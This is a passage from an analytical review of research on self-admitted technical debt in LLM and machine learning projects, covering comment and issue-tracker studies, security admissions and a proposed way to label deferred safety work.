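The self-harm comment would again be requirement debt, because it describes a missing feature. It is unclear how common requirement debt is, because the paper reports it as 11.9% of classified debt in one place and 23.1% in another. The paper also gives two figures for design debt, 14.6% and 11.2%, and two for the three new types together, 22.4% and 15%. It reports 11.1% for workarounds and model dependency combined, but its separate figures for them, 6.3% and 11.2%, add up to 17.5%.

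Different totals could explain one of these conflicts. The researchers found 211 genuine admissions among their 377 sampled comments and classified 143 of them by type. A count of 32 comments is 22.4% of 143 but 15.2% of 211. Switching between these totals does not explain the difference between 23.1% and 11.9%.

The 68 admissions left out of the classification contained only the word "TODO" or gave too little context to classify. If the same share held for safety admissions, someone searching for safety work couldn't recognise about a third of them from the comment alone. A bare "TODO" inside an empty function called `check_permissions` may well mark a missing guardrail, but a reader can tell only from the surrounding code.

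A sample of 143 is also small for finding something rare. Even if none of those comments concerned safety, up to about 2% of all classifiable admissions still could (statisticians estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the sample size). The assumed rate of one safety admission per 1,000 comments may be too high, though. At that rate, about 500 of the roughly 11,100 genuine admissions in the LLM projects would concern safety, as would about six of the 143. The paper doesn't report how many do.

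Someone could check by rereading the comments. The researchers have published data from their studies. Rereading all 2,674 comments at five minutes each would take about 223 hours.

An ordinary code checker wouldn't be a substitute for mining comments. Pepe and colleagues ran Prospector, which combines several such tools for Python, on the files containing 432 of the comments they studied. It gave a related warning for 21 of them, and only 4 of those were specific to deep learning. Code checkers look for patterns such as unused variables and overlong functions, and a missing safeguard often leaves no such pattern.

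### Alignment and evaluation code

In an LLM project, developers use the alignment stage to train an existing model further so that it follows instructions and suits people's preferences, and the evaluation stage to measure how well it performs. Selvanayagam and colleagues used file paths and content to assign admitted debt to these and other stages. They don't give the number of comments behind their percentages, so the table shows the count each percentage would give for the 143 classified comments and for all 211 genuine admissions.

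| Stage | Share of debt | Comments, if out of 143 | Comments, if out of 211 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment and monitoring | 30% | 43 | 63 |
| General (shared code) | 24% | 34 | 51 |
| Pretraining | 23% | 33 | 49 |
| Data preparation | 10% | 14 | 21 |
| Evaluation | 8% | 11 | 17 |
| Alignment | 4% | 6 | 8 |

With so few comments, chance could easily change the shares. If 6 of 143 comments were in alignment code and 11 were in evaluation code, the 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 9% for alignment code and 4% to 13% for evaluation code. The intervals overlap, so the data do not establish that alignment code contains less admitted debt than evaluation code.

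Older projects also had little admitted debt in evaluation code. In the study by OBrien and colleagues, 26 of the 556 labels specific to machine learning (4.7%) were in evaluation, compared with 190 in data preprocessing.

Selvanayagam and colleagues infer that debt in evaluation and alignment is "generally less critical" because the jobs in these stages are short and need modest computing resources, and developers can change the scripts without disturbing the rest of the project. This reasoning may help a team decide which code to tidy first, but it doesn't show that the missing work is less important for safety.

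The shares are not adjusted for how much code each stage has. If alignment code contained 2% of all comments and 4% of the admissions, its comments would be twice as likely as average to admit debt. This adjustment can reverse a comparison, as it does with the figures from Aljohani and Do. They report that OpenAI has the highest occurrence of debt, because files that use only OpenAI's models contain 54% of the flagged comments. But those files also contain 58% of all comments. The detector flagged 1.7% of their comments, slightly below the overall rate, while it flagged 2.4% of comments in files that use only LangChain.

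A low count may also mean that developers didn't record the problem, or recorded it somewhere other than the code comments. Pepe and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to use comments for problems that stop a system from working, and usually open an issue or ask for help on a forum instead. A team might treat a serious safety gap the same way, and a study of its code comments would then miss the gap.

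Selvanayagam and colleagues quote only one comment from these stages, "TODO: add ROUGE metric". ROUGE measures how many words and phrases a generated text, usually a summary, shares with a text written by a person. Without it, a team knows less about the quality of its summaries, but probably nobody gets hurt. If the same file contained the comment "TODO: test whether the model refuses to help with poisons", it would count the same in the table.

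Debt in evaluation code may also be hard to repay. OBrien and colleagues found that when developers removed comments admitting debt in evaluation code, the accompanying code changes were large, possibly because several models shared the same metrics. This is weak evidence, since developers had removed only about a quarter of the sampled comments, which would leave roughly seven evaluation labels to measure.

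In *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025) discussed possible causes of debt with nine machine learning professionals in two focus groups. The participants considered data preprocessing the most critical stage, but they also found relevant problems in evaluation. A metric that doesn't match the project's goals can make a model look better than it is, and the team may later have to redo a lot of work. If the metric measures safety, the team might also release a model it should have held back.

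Much safety work would fall under deployment and monitoring rather than alignment or evaluation, because output filters and permission checks run while people use the system. Deployment and monitoring is also the stage with the most admitted debt. The examples Selvanayagam and colleagues quote from that stage, such as "TODO: implement dynamic batching", which would let the system process requests in groups, concern speed and memory. The paper doesn't report how many of the stage's comments concern guardrails.

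### How long admissions stay in the code

Many comments in which developers admit technical debt are still in the code when researchers collect their data, so how long they will last is unknown. Leaving them out would make debt look shorter-lived than it is, because the average would exclude the comments that last longest. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include these unfinished cases.

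The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each time a comment disappears, the estimated share of surviving comments is multiplied by

1 − (comments removed at that time / comments still under observation just before).

In an example with five comments, developers remove three, after 100, 300 and 350 days. The other two are still in place when their records end, after 200 and 400 days. After the first removal, the estimated share of comments still in place is 4/5, or 80%. On day 300, developers remove one of the three comments still under observation, so the estimate drops to 0.80 × 2/3, or 53%. On day 350 it halves to 27%. The median survival time is when the estimate first falls to half or below, which here is 350 days. The average for the three removed comments alone is 250 days.

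Selvanayagam and colleagues applied this method to the full history of their projects.

| | LLM projects | Machine learning projects | Ordinary projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days before a project's first admission | 492 | 204 | 1,005 |
| Median days an admission lasts | 553 | 401 | 776 |
| Share of all admissions removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| Share of first admissions in a file removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

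In LLM projects, a comment admitting technical debt typically lasts about a year and a half, and about half of all such comments were still there at the end of the study period. These figures include ordinary comments that the detector mistook for admissions, which may stay as long as the code does because there is no debt to fix.

Selvanayagam and colleagues (last row of the table) conclude that the first shortcut in a file usually becomes permanent because later code depends on it. If that were also true of safety work, developers would rarely add a guardrail they had put off when creating a file.

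However, the last two rows must be counting different things, because their figures don't fit together. In the ordinary projects, the researchers counted 14,805 admissions and found that developers had removed 55.8% of them, which leaves about 6,500 in place. Yet 10,359 files had a first admission, and developers removed only 432 of those admissions, which leaves more than 9,900.

The LLM figures are arithmetically possible, but they would mean that developers removed 82% of later admissions and only 4% of first ones. Some difference is believable because early decisions are harder to undo. A difference this large may come from how the researchers matched comments across file versions, so the 4.2% needs checking before anyone relies on it.

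Some of the timings are also odd. The median LLM file supposedly went 1,144 days before its first admission, but a repository that began after November 2022 was at most about 1,100 days old when data collection ended. For machine learning files, the median was 441 days, while Bhatia and colleagues had found 10. Selvanayagam and colleagues attribute the increase to projects maturing and losing many of their experimental files. This explanation works only if the newer analysis left out deleted files, because a file's creation date and the date of its first admission don't change as the project ages.

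Removal rates depend heavily on the counting method. OBrien and colleagues found that developers had removed 18,319 of 68,820 admissions in machine learning projects, or 27%, about half the rate in the table. They counted an admission as removed only if they could match the deleted comment to an earlier one with the same text, so a comment that was reworded before it was deleted counted as still present. Their data also ended in January 2021, which left developers little time to remove the later comments.

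A removed comment doesn't prove that anyone did the work, because the developer may have deleted the whole file or just the note. OBrien and colleagues also found a few comments that had stayed in the code after they were no longer relevant. In a search for safety work, treating a removed comment as finished work could hide a gap that still exists, and counting an outdated comment could report a gap that someone has already closed.

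Recupito and colleagues looked at when developers write admissions. Of the 185 comments they studied, 81 date from the first quarter of the project's commits (saved changes), 98 from the middle half and 6 from the last quarter, so developers added them at the highest rate in the first quarter. Developers most often wrote them while building a feature (64 comments) or fixing a bug (55).

Recupito and colleagues also conclude that developers resolve some kinds of debt faster than others, but their data can't show this because they included only comments that were still in the code. A short lifetime in this sample means that someone wrote the comment recently, not that anyone resolved it quickly.

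Selvanayagam and colleagues tried to predict which admissions would last. They trained a model to distinguish the quarter that stayed longest from the quarter that developers removed fastest, and it was right 82% of the time in LLM projects. Leaving out the middle half made the task easier. The best predictors were the number of lines changed in the commit and the size of the file. The researchers did not use the comments' content as a predictor or report survival times by stage, so their results can't show whether safety admissions last longer than others.

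OBrien and colleagues compared how long admissions lasted in different stages, measured by the number of commits before removal. Admissions lasted longest in prediction code, which runs a trained model on new inputs and is a natural place for a guardrail. But only 11 of their 556 specific labels were in that code, and developers had removed only some of those comments, so the result may be due to chance.

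## What issue trackers add to code comments

A comment that admits debt is often a few words beside a line of code. The version history shows who wrote it and when, but rarely whether anyone else agreed. An issue comes with a discussion, and it may also have labels, a person assigned to it and a closing date. These details can show that a project's developers knew about missing safety work and chose to postpone it. But on most public trackers anyone with an account can open an issue, so the person who opened it may be a user with no part in the project or in any decision to postpone the work.

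### When an issue counts as an admission

In an invented example, a user opens an issue because a chatbot sometimes repeats phone numbers from its training data. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, replies, "Known problem, we'll add a filter after the release." The issue began as a bug report, but the reply is a safety admission, which someone who read only the title and description would miss.

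One way to find admitted debt is to trust developers' own labels. For *Beyond the Code*, Xavier, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) collected 406 closed issues that developers had labelled as technical debt. They discarded 120 (30%) because the issues were duplicates, contained only discussion, asked for new features or otherwise did not clearly show anyone repaying debt. The person who opened an issue did not have to be the one who took the shortcut.

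The other way to find debt in an issue tracker is to read the text of the issues. Li, Soliman and Avgeriou (2020), in *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers*, marked every sentence that matched an indicator such as "lack of tests" or "outdated documentation". They counted a defect as debt only if developers had found it and then ignored or deferred it. In one issue from the Camel project, a developer noted that newer versions worked and added, "Hunting this down on 2.11.x is low priority."

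Deferred defects are a small part of the debt that researchers find in issue trackers. *Identifying Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Tracking Systems using Machine Learning* (Li, Soliman and Avgeriou, 2022) describes a dataset of 4,200 labelled issues from seven projects, with each title, description and comment treated as a separate section. Of 23,180 sections, 3,277 (14.1%) contained an admission of debt. Of these, 25 were about deferred defects, 67 about partly finished requirements and 158 about missing tests. An admission of deferred safety work could belong to any of these groups, so the largest labelled set of issues has few examples that resemble one.

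The share of issues found to contain debt depends partly on how much of each issue the researchers read. Dai and Kruchten, in *Detecting Technical Debt through Issue Trackers*, read the summaries and descriptions of 8,149 issues from a commercial tracker and found debt in 331 (4%). Li and colleagues (2020) read the comments as well and found debt in 117 of 500 issues (23%). The two studies also used different projects and definitions, so the extra reading explains only part of the gap.

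### What developers admit in issues, and whether they fix it

The 286 issues that Xavier and colleagues kept came from five projects, mostly the code editor VS Code and the code-hosting platform GitLab. Design flaws made up 59% of them and missing or makeshift tests 9%. Only three issues concerned security, and the researchers had no category for safety. None of the five is a machine learning project, so these shares are a poor guide to what an AI project's tracker would contain.

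The same study offers the best estimate of how much a search of comments would miss. The researchers found the code changes that closed 167 of the issues. They ran SATD Detector on the lines that developers had deleted in each change, and it flagged a comment in 48 cases (29%). The other 71% of issues apparently had no matching comment. The true overlap could be lower, because some flagged comments were not admissions (one was a set of upgrade instructions for GitLab users). It could also be higher, because the tool misses some admissions and the researchers did not check comments that stayed in the code after the fix.

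In the 500 issues from Hadoop and Camel, Li and colleagues found 152 separate debts, of which developers had resolved 109 (71.7%). They compared this with a study by Maldonado and colleagues, in which developers had removed 76.7% of the admissions of debt in comments (the figure for LLM projects was about half). The two percentages measure different things. Li and colleagues sampled only finished issues with a linked code change, which excluded open issues, where unresolved debt is most likely. The comment figure counts comments that disappeared, whether or not anyone did the work.

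All the issues in the sample were finished, but 28.3% of the debts in them remained unresolved, and these may matter more for safety than the resolved ones. A team can close an issue after fixing its main problem without adding a test that someone in the discussion said was missing.

Debt in issues also seemed to disappear much faster. In Hadoop the median was 2 days for issues and 159 days for comments, and Li and colleagues advise developers to put urgent debt in the tracker. But reviewers had spotted 70 of the 152 debts in proposed changes that were not yet part of the software. The author of such a change can often correct it within a day. A comment in the code usually marks debt that has already passed review, so the comparison does not show that moving a note from a comment to an issue would get the work done sooner. Xavier and colleagues found that issues labelled as debt took a median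 of 16.7 days to close, compared with 4.0 days for all other issues, although the fixes were about the same size.

An issue's date shows when someone reported a gap, which may be long after the gap appeared. Li and colleagues could identify who had created the debt in 84 cases, and in only 11 of those had the same person reported it. Xavier and colleagues asked developers how the debt in their issues arose. Of the 27 who gave a reason, 12 had taken a shortcut to ship earlier and 9 had not known of a better design at the time. Showing that a team postponed safety work requires finding out when the team learned of the gap, and the issue's discussion is usually the best place to look.

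### Detectors that cover several sources

Developers write differently in issues than in comments. "Hack", "todo" and "workaround" are among the most typical words for admitted debt in comments, while "typo", "leak" and "flaky" are typical in issues. When Li and colleagues searched issues for Potdar and Shihab's 62 phrases, precision was 52% but recall was only 2%. A neural network reached an F1 score of 0.26 on issues when trained on comments alone and 0.69 when trained on labelled issues. Training on comments first helped a little when only 100 labelled issue sections were available, but not with the full set. A detector for safety admissions would probably also need labelled examples from both comments and issues.

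Li and colleagues' four-source detector used one network with separate output layers for comments, commit messages, pull requests and issues. The network can learn what the sources have in common, while each output layer adjusts to one source. The detector identified four types of debt, which is harder than a yes-or-no decision. Its average F1 score was 0.67 for comments and 0.56 for issues. Melin and colleagues used the same design with a newer language model in their 2026 work on scientific software. The separate output layers raised the average score by only about 0.02.

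Both teams then ran their detectors on large collections of unlabelled text. The table gives the share of texts each detector flagged, including false alarms.

| Source | Any debt, 103 Apache projects | Any debt, 23 scientific projects | Scientific debt, same 23 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code comments | 5.2% | 2.0% | 0.17% |
| Commit messages | 11.3% | 6.0% | 0.06% |
| Issue sections | 13.0% | 9.6% | 1.22% |
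| Pull request sections | 15.0% | 12.0% | 0.36% |

Scientific debt, which could make a program's results wrong, was about seven times as common in issue sections as in comments. The detector flagged 2,651 texts as scientific debt, 46% in issues and 28% in comments. False alarms are less of a concern here than for comments. At the benchmark's average error rate, about 190 of the 1,227 flagged issue sections would be false alarms, although the rate for issues alone may be higher.

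If safety admissions followed the same pattern, with one per 1,000 comments but seven per 1,000 issue sections, the hypothetical detector's precision would be 7.4% on comments and 36% on issues. Nobody has tested whether safety admissions follow this pattern.

The better source may also depend on the type of work deferred. In the Apache projects, the detector flagged 36,499 issue sections and 16,152 comments about test debt, but 4,470 issue sections and 61,256 comments about requirement debt. A postponed safety test might therefore be easier to find in the tracker, and an unfinished output filter in the code comments. Part of the difference probably comes from classification, since an unfinished function looks like a feature request when someone describes it in an issue.

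Issues can't replace comments altogether. In 61% of the Apache contributions, developers changed the code directly, without an issue or a pull request. If they postponed a safeguard in one of those changes, a code comment or commit message may be the only public record.

### Debt that waits for something else

Some comments depend on an issue in another project's tracker. *Wait For It* (Maipradit, Treude and colleagues, 2019) calls this "on-hold" debt, meaning that the developer is waiting for an event, or for someone else to finish a piece of software, before doing the work. In Camel, one developer copied code from Spring, a framework that Camel uses, and left a comment that linked to a Spring bug report and said the copy could be removed once the bug was resolved. Xavier and colleagues quote a similar comment from VS Code, "This can be removed once this is fixed upstream", followed by an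 issue number from another project.

Maipradit and colleagues read 335 code changes in which developers had apparently removed an admission. About 5% of the admissions said the developer was waiting for something. The researchers then built a classifier to find these "on-hold" comments and extract the condition the developer was waiting for. It had an AUC of 0.83, meaning it would rank a random on-hold comment above a random other comment 83% of the time. It identified 90% of the conditions correctly.

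A tool could use the extracted condition to watch the other tracker and alert the developer when the issue closes. Without an alert, a comment such as "TODO: turn the moderation filter back on once the upstream bug is fixed" might be forgotten, and the filter might stay off for a year even if the bug is fixed within a week. The developer would still have to check why the issue closed, because the other team may have decided not to fix the bug.

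Maipradit and colleagues also found that in 58% of the cases where developers removed a genuine admission, they had not fixed the problem it described. Often they had deleted the surrounding code instead.

### Why label searches fail in AI repositories

Searching for a "safety" label would probably miss most safety issues in AI repositories, because few issues are labelled. In the largest study here, *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 24,953 issues from 576 repositories with the official code for papers at ten AI conferences. Only 7.81% of the repositories used labels, and only 11.42% of the issues had one. If safety issues were labelled as often as others, the search would miss almost 89% of them even if every labelled safety issue had a "safety" label. In practice it would miss more, because the ten most common labels were general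 ones such as "bug", "enhancement" and "question".

On GitHub, only people with certain permissions in a repository can label an issue, so a user who reports that a model gives dangerous advice usually has to rely on a maintainer to label the report as a safety issue. Yang and colleagues also found that labelled issues were more likely to be closed, perhaps because a label usually means that a maintainer has read the issue. If so, a search by label would tend to miss the reports that maintainers had ignored.

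Debt labels are rare outside AI as well. Xavier and colleagues searched the 5,000 most popular GitHub repositories for debt-labelled issues that had closed within a six-month period, and found them in 23. Ozkaya (2022) notes in *Detecting Discussions of Technical Debt* that developers often discuss debt informally without labelling it consistently. For that study, experts read more than 1,900 tickets from the Chromium browser project, and a classifier trained on their judgements estimated labels for the remaining 475,000.

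Closing rates are also weak evidence about safety work. In the AI repositories, 67.5% of issues were closed, half of them within four days. The people who had opened the issues closed 40% of these themselves. Many were questions about installing or running the code, which need only a quick answer. Another 11.79% of all issues typically drew no response from anyone but the person who opened them. An ignored report of a safety gap does not show that the maintainers accept that the gap exists, so it is not yet an admission.

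Yang and colleagues sorted a sample of 384 issues into 13 categories. The largest were runtime errors (23%) and unclear instructions (20%), and there was no category for safety. Some issues may still have concerned safety, because each was categorised only by its main purpose. A complaint about harmful output could be under "abnormal behaviour", and a request for a filter under "enhancement". The repositories are also unusual, since universities and other academic owners ran 513 of the 576 and their papers date from 2022 or earlier. Maintainers of today's chatbots and agents may use labels more often and receive more safety reports.

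### Classifying ethics and safety issues automatically

Without reliable labels, a detector has to use an issue's text and other details. In *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects*, Win, Wang and Tan (2023) took this approach to ethical complaints. They searched GitHub for "ethic", "unfair" and related words, read 1,235 results and kept 316. From these they derived 15 types of unethical behaviour, including copying code without credit, violating privacy and leaving a known vulnerability unfixed.

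Their tool, Etor, detects six of the types with hand-written rules. To find hidden self-promotion, for example, it looks for an issue that links to another repository and whose author contributes to that repository but not to the one where the issue appears. This works because a tracker records who wrote each issue, while the text of a code comment does not identify its author.

Win and colleagues ran Etor on 195,621 issues and pull requests from 1,765 repositories. They report an average true positive rate of 74.8%, using the term to mean precision, the share of flagged cases that were correct. This does not measure how many cases Etor missed. Of the 548 correct detections, 424 were repositories without a licence, which a program can find without reading any issues. For the two types of case that Etor looked for in individual issues, 96 of the 196 flags (49%) were correct.

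The researchers left out vulnerable code because detecting it would require more sophisticated analysis, and privacy violations because a program can't easily isolate the affected parts of a project. These two types, the closest to safety, made up 63 of the 316 issues the researchers had read by hand. Keyword searches can also return irrelevant issues. A search for biased models using the word "unfair" would match one user's complaint about how a maintainer had closed an issue: "It's a bit unfair to just close something without explaining why?"

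Language models have done better on a task closer to safety. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, human reviewers confirmed 69% of the issues that three models had picked out as safety failures of coding agents, although it is unclear how many real failures the models rejected. A search for deferred safety work would also need to find a reply in which a maintainer accepts the problem and puts off the fix. A model could do this by reading the whole discussion and checking which participants maintain the project.

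### What public trackers leave out

Many companies publish their code but plan their work in a private tracker. Outsiders usually can't see these trackers, but Dai and Kruchten had access to a commercial one.

Many projects ask people to report vulnerabilities privately so that attackers don't learn about them before there is a fix. While the repair is pending, the public tracker may therefore have no issue about a guardrail that attackers could easily bypass. The project may publish an advisory afterwards, but by then the work is no longer deferred.

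Some projects use a bot that closes issues after a period without activity. A safety request can therefore be closed even though nobody has rejected it or done the work, and a search limited to open issues would miss it. The bot's last message usually gives the reason for closing. Both Li and colleagues and Melin and colleagues removed bot comments before analysing their data, because those comments don't contain developers' admissions of technical debt. A search for deferred safety work should keep them, at least to find out why an issue was closed.

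People also discuss problems outside issue trackers. Yang and colleagues mention Stack Overflow, where users can ask questions about AI software, and emails to repository owners, which researchers generally can't read. Developers use chat servers and discussion pages on model-hosting sites too. A maintainer might agree in a chat to postpone a safety test and never open an issue about it.

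## Security admissions as a test case for safety

Researchers have already searched admitted technical debt for security flaws. Those searches are the closest test of whether a search for safety admissions could work. Security and safety admissions both depend on what could go wrong, rather than on which part of the software is unfinished. For example, a missing test, a clumsy design and a half-written function can each leave an opening for an attacker.

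Security is also the easier case because it has a public catalogue of weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and many tools that scan code for them.

### Security admissions in four sources

In *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (2024), Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues started with 8,812 admissions that Li and colleagues had labelled in comments, commit messages, issues and pull requests. They searched these for 288 security keywords, such as "leak" and "thread-safe". Two of the researchers, both with security experience, then independently judged whether each match could indicate a security flaw. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.65. After discussing their disagreements, they kept 201 admissions, or 2.3% of the total.

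| Source | Admissions | With a security keyword | Confirmed | Share of matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code comments | 4,071 | 180 | 29 | 16% |
| Commit messages | 747 | 45 | 33 | 73% |
| Issue sections | 3,276 | 284 | 123 | 43% |
| Pull requests | 718 | 37 | 16 | 43% |
| All | 8,812 | 546 | 201 | 37% |

The keywords worked worst on code comments, partly because "hack" is both a security word and one of the most common words for ordinary debt in comments, as in "Hack to allow external control". The keywords worked best on commit messages, but those mostly record finished work, as in "Fix open file leak in log cleaner integration tests". Issues were the richest source of pending security work. About 3.8% of the admissions in issues concerned security, compared with 0.7% of those in comments.

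The 201 admissions came from every type of debt in the dataset. Most (145) were about code or design, 34 were about unfinished requirements and 8 were about tests. A search limited to one type would have missed many of them.

The researchers then matched the admissions to 25 CWE types, eight of which were on the 2023 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. The most common type was the race condition, in which two processes use the same resource without coordination. There were 34 such cases, including "Cache producer is not thread safe". Another 15 cases concerned unchecked input, such as "TODO: Validate port as numeric".

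The label counts add up to 221, so some admissions evidently received more than one label. Of these labels, 69 (31%) were for notes too vague to match any type, such as a reviewer's remark that "The original logic looks not safe".

Some of the matches are debatable. The researchers put "Memory leak from the main thread on shutdown" under a type for operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer, although CWE has a separate type for memory that a program fails to release. Their example of cross-site scripting, an attack that plants code in a web page, is an issue that describes an odd-looking prefix as a deliberate security measure, which is an existing protection rather than a missing one. The researchers did not test whether the code behind the 201 admissions was vulnerable.

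### Why developers write these notes in public

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also surveyed 222 open-source contributors. Almost 90% had written a note that pointed to a security problem, though a third of all respondents did so only rarely. When the researchers asked for further motives, 51 people said that such notes help collaborators find and fix weak code, and 40 wanted to promote a security culture. Ten wrote them as reminders, including one who explained, "if I do not write something I will forget it in some months".

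Respondents split evenly on whether the notes create risks. The most common worry, which 131 people raised, was that attackers could use the notes to find vulnerabilities.

The same worry applies to safety. Anyone who read a hypothetical comment such as "TODO: filter misses requests in base64" (a way of encoding text) would learn how to get past the filter, so a careful developer might keep such a comment out of public records.

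### The 2026 follow-up, step by step

Two years later, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues compared security admissions with the output of static analysis tools, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it.

The 2026 team drew its data from the collection of 859,774 functions (named blocks of code) described in *MADE-WIC* (Mock, Melegati and colleagues, 2024). It used a subset of 144,358 functions from ten C and C++ projects, including Android, Chromium and the Linux kernel. The team reports 3,279 admissions in this subset, exactly the sum of the 1,237 functions matched by Potdar and Shihab's phrases and the 2,042 matched by the four tags. Functions that matched both ways may therefore have been counted twice.

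The researchers searched the comment directly above each of these functions for the same 288 keywords and found 361 candidates. Two researchers judged each candidate by the same rule as before and kept 135 (37%) after discussion. That share was the same as in 2024, but agreement between the two researchers fell to a kappa of 0.34.

If each labeller accepted about 37% of the candidates, a kappa of 0.34 would mean that they disagreed on about 110 of the 361. At the same acceptance rate, the 2024 search's kappa of 0.65 would mean disagreement on about 90 of 546. Agreement may have dropped because the material was different, since more than half of the 2024 candidates came from issues, while the new ones were all code comments. The rule is also lenient, because almost any missing check could indicate a flaw, and two experts may differ on how remote a possibility to count.

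One researcher next tried to match the 135 confirmed admissions to CWE types, and another reviewed the choices. They disagreed on only four, but the reviewer could see the first researcher's answers and so was more likely to accept them. They found a type for 115 of the admissions, with 33 different types in all.

The team then ran three tools on the code with their default settings. Semgrep, which matches patterns in the structure of code, flagged nothing. Flawfinder, which looks for calls to 222 risky functions, flagged 24 cases. A set of rules based on CWE's own code examples flagged 113. Together the tools flagged 114 of the 135 cases, or 84%. (The paper says that Flawfinder and the rules overlapped in one case, but these totals require 23.)

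This does not mean that the tools confirmed 84% of the admissions. When Mock and colleagues ran rules of this kind on all 144,358 functions, with or without an admission, the rules flagged 26% overall and 62% in the video software FFmpeg. A tool that raises so many warnings will often flag a function for reasons unrelated to its comment.

That seems to have happened here. The tools reported 24 types of weakness and the comments pointed to 33, but only four types appeared in both lists. The researchers also paired each type from a comment with each type that a tool reported for the same function, which gave 147 different pairs. They judged 6.42% of the pairs closely related and 85.71% unrelated, and could not agree on 8.16%. These add up to slightly more than 100%, so the first figure is probably a misprint for 6.12%, or nine pairs.

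No tool flagged the other 21 admissions. One of them reads "TODO: Should check and handle checksum". A checksum is a number used to detect whether data has changed. Because the check is missing, there is no suspicious line of code for a tool to match.

### What complementarity means

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues conclude that comments and tools are complementary, meaning that they provide different information about security. They do not claim that comments are better for finding vulnerabilities, and their data could not show it. Every function in the sample was included because it had a confirmed security admission, so all 135 cases had such comments by design, and the tools could at best equal that detection rate. A fair test of accuracy would also need functions without admissions and independent evidence of which functions were vulnerable.

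The 6.42% is the share of comment and warning pairs that match, so it is not a detection rate either. Suppose a comment warns of a race condition, and the tools report a race condition, a risky text function and a mistake in the order of operations. Only one of the three pairs matches, although the tools found what the developer had described. Each extra warning lowers the percentage without making the tools worse at finding the original problem.

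The researchers also asked 72 practitioners with some security experience how they use such notes. About 6% said they always used them alongside a tool's output, 31% often, 21% sometimes and 9% rarely, and nobody chose "never". The paper does not account for the remaining third.

Participants rated how well tools and notes helped them understand and fix five types of weakness. Notes had the higher average rating in nine of the ten comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only for fixing race conditions, where it was about half a point on a six-point scale. That is plausible, because a race condition depends on which parts of a program run at the same time, and a developer may know this even when a tool can't work it out from the code.

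Almost all participants found notes useful for identifying the type of weakness, but about a quarter tended to disagree that notes help identify how an attacker might strike. One participant valued notes for answering questions a tool can't, such as "why has it not been fixed yet?" The researchers collected these opinions but did not measure whether anyone fixed a flaw faster with a note.

If admitted debt and vulnerabilities had much in common, a model that learned to detect both might do better at each. Russo, Melegati and Mock (2025), in *Leveraging multi-task learning to improve the detection of SATD and vulnerability*, tested such a model and found no significant gain over separate models. The separate vulnerability detector had room to improve, with an F1 score of only 0.60 on part of the data. They suggest that only some kinds of debt may relate to security. A detector trained on ordinary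 debt would therefore be unlikely to learn by itself which debts are dangerous.

### A design for labelling safety admissions

Researchers could adapt the same procedure to safety. The design below is an illustration, and its comments and counts are invented.

Under the security rule, labellers decided whether a note "could indicate" a flaw, which left too much to each labeller's judgement. A safety rule could define deferred safety work more precisely by requiring the labeller to write down who might be harmed, by which output or action, and how the missing work would prevent, detect or limit that harm. If the comment and the surrounding code don't provide the answers, the labeller should choose "needs context" instead of guessing.

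The labellers should then try out the definition on a small sample. For *Demystifying Issues, Causes and Solutions in LLM Open-Source Projects* (2024), two researchers first labelled 50 issues independently and reached a kappa of 0.84 on which ones were relevant. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, two annotators labelled 100 issues with the lead researcher before working alone. They then reached kappas of 0.93 and 1.00 against the lead researcher's labels, on sets of 30 and 39 issues. The shared practice probably helped, although sorting failures into categories, as they did, is easier than deciding whether the writer of a five-word comment is admitting a failure.

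A search for deferred safety work could use a list of words for harms ("self-harm", "toxic"), controls ("moderation", "sandbox", "permission") and evaluations ("jailbreak", "red team"). Someone should check each word against real comments before the search. When Mock and colleagues reviewed the 288 security keywords for their own labels, they kept only 89.

Many matches will still be false. "Safetensors" is a file format for storing a model's weights, and "alignment" may refer to matching a recording with its transcript. "Thread-safe" was a good keyword for security, where race conditions were the most common type in 2024, but most code that isn't thread-safe will never hurt anyone.

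Other comments are safety admissions without using a safety word. For example, "TODO: ask the user first" is a safety admission if it appears above a command that deletes the user's files. To catch such cases, the search should also look at names in the code and collect every admission in a file called `permissions.py` or a function called `moderate_reply`.

A program keeps the comments that a debt detector has flagged and that also match a word or a location. Two people then label each comment independently and calculate kappa before discussing their labels. They should publish both sets of labels, since the disagreements show where the definition is unclear.

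If there are too many candidates to read, a random sample will do. For *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026), researchers drew 384 of 2,613 issues, the usual size for estimating a percentage to within 5 points with 95% confidence:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

**Sample the unflagged text.** To estimate recall, the labellers also have to read some of the comments the filter rejected, ideally mixed with flagged ones so that they don't know which are which. Then

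recall ≈ confirmed / (confirmed + share found in the sample × number of unflagged comments).

Suppose the collection has 20,000 comments from files that handle prompts, permissions and evaluations. The filter flags 600, and the labellers confirm 150 as safety admissions. They read 1,000 of the other 19,400 and find five more, or 0.5%. That suggests the filter missed about 97, so its recall is about 61%. Because five is a small number, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 40% to 83%. If they read 4,000 comments and found 20 admissions, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 50% and 72%.

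Neither security study included this step. The researchers read only admissions that contained a keyword, so nobody knows how many security admissions they missed.

### Six comments, labelled

Here is how the definition would apply to six invented comments.

| Comment | Where it is | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| "TODO: make this thread-safe" | A cache in a training script | Not a safety admission | The likely result is a crash or a corrupted file. Above an agent's spending limit the same words would count, because two payments could pass the check at once. |
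| "FIXME: switch to safetensors" | A loader for models that users download | Security admission | Some older formats allow a file to run code when a program opens it. The danger comes from an attacker's file and not from the model's behaviour. |
| "XXX: returns True for now" | A function that decides whether an agent may run a command | Safety admission | The function approves every command, so the guardrail exists in name only. |
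| "Never ran this on dosage questions" | The release script of a medical chatbot | Safety admission | The team is releasing the chatbot without an evaluation that could reveal dangerous advice. |
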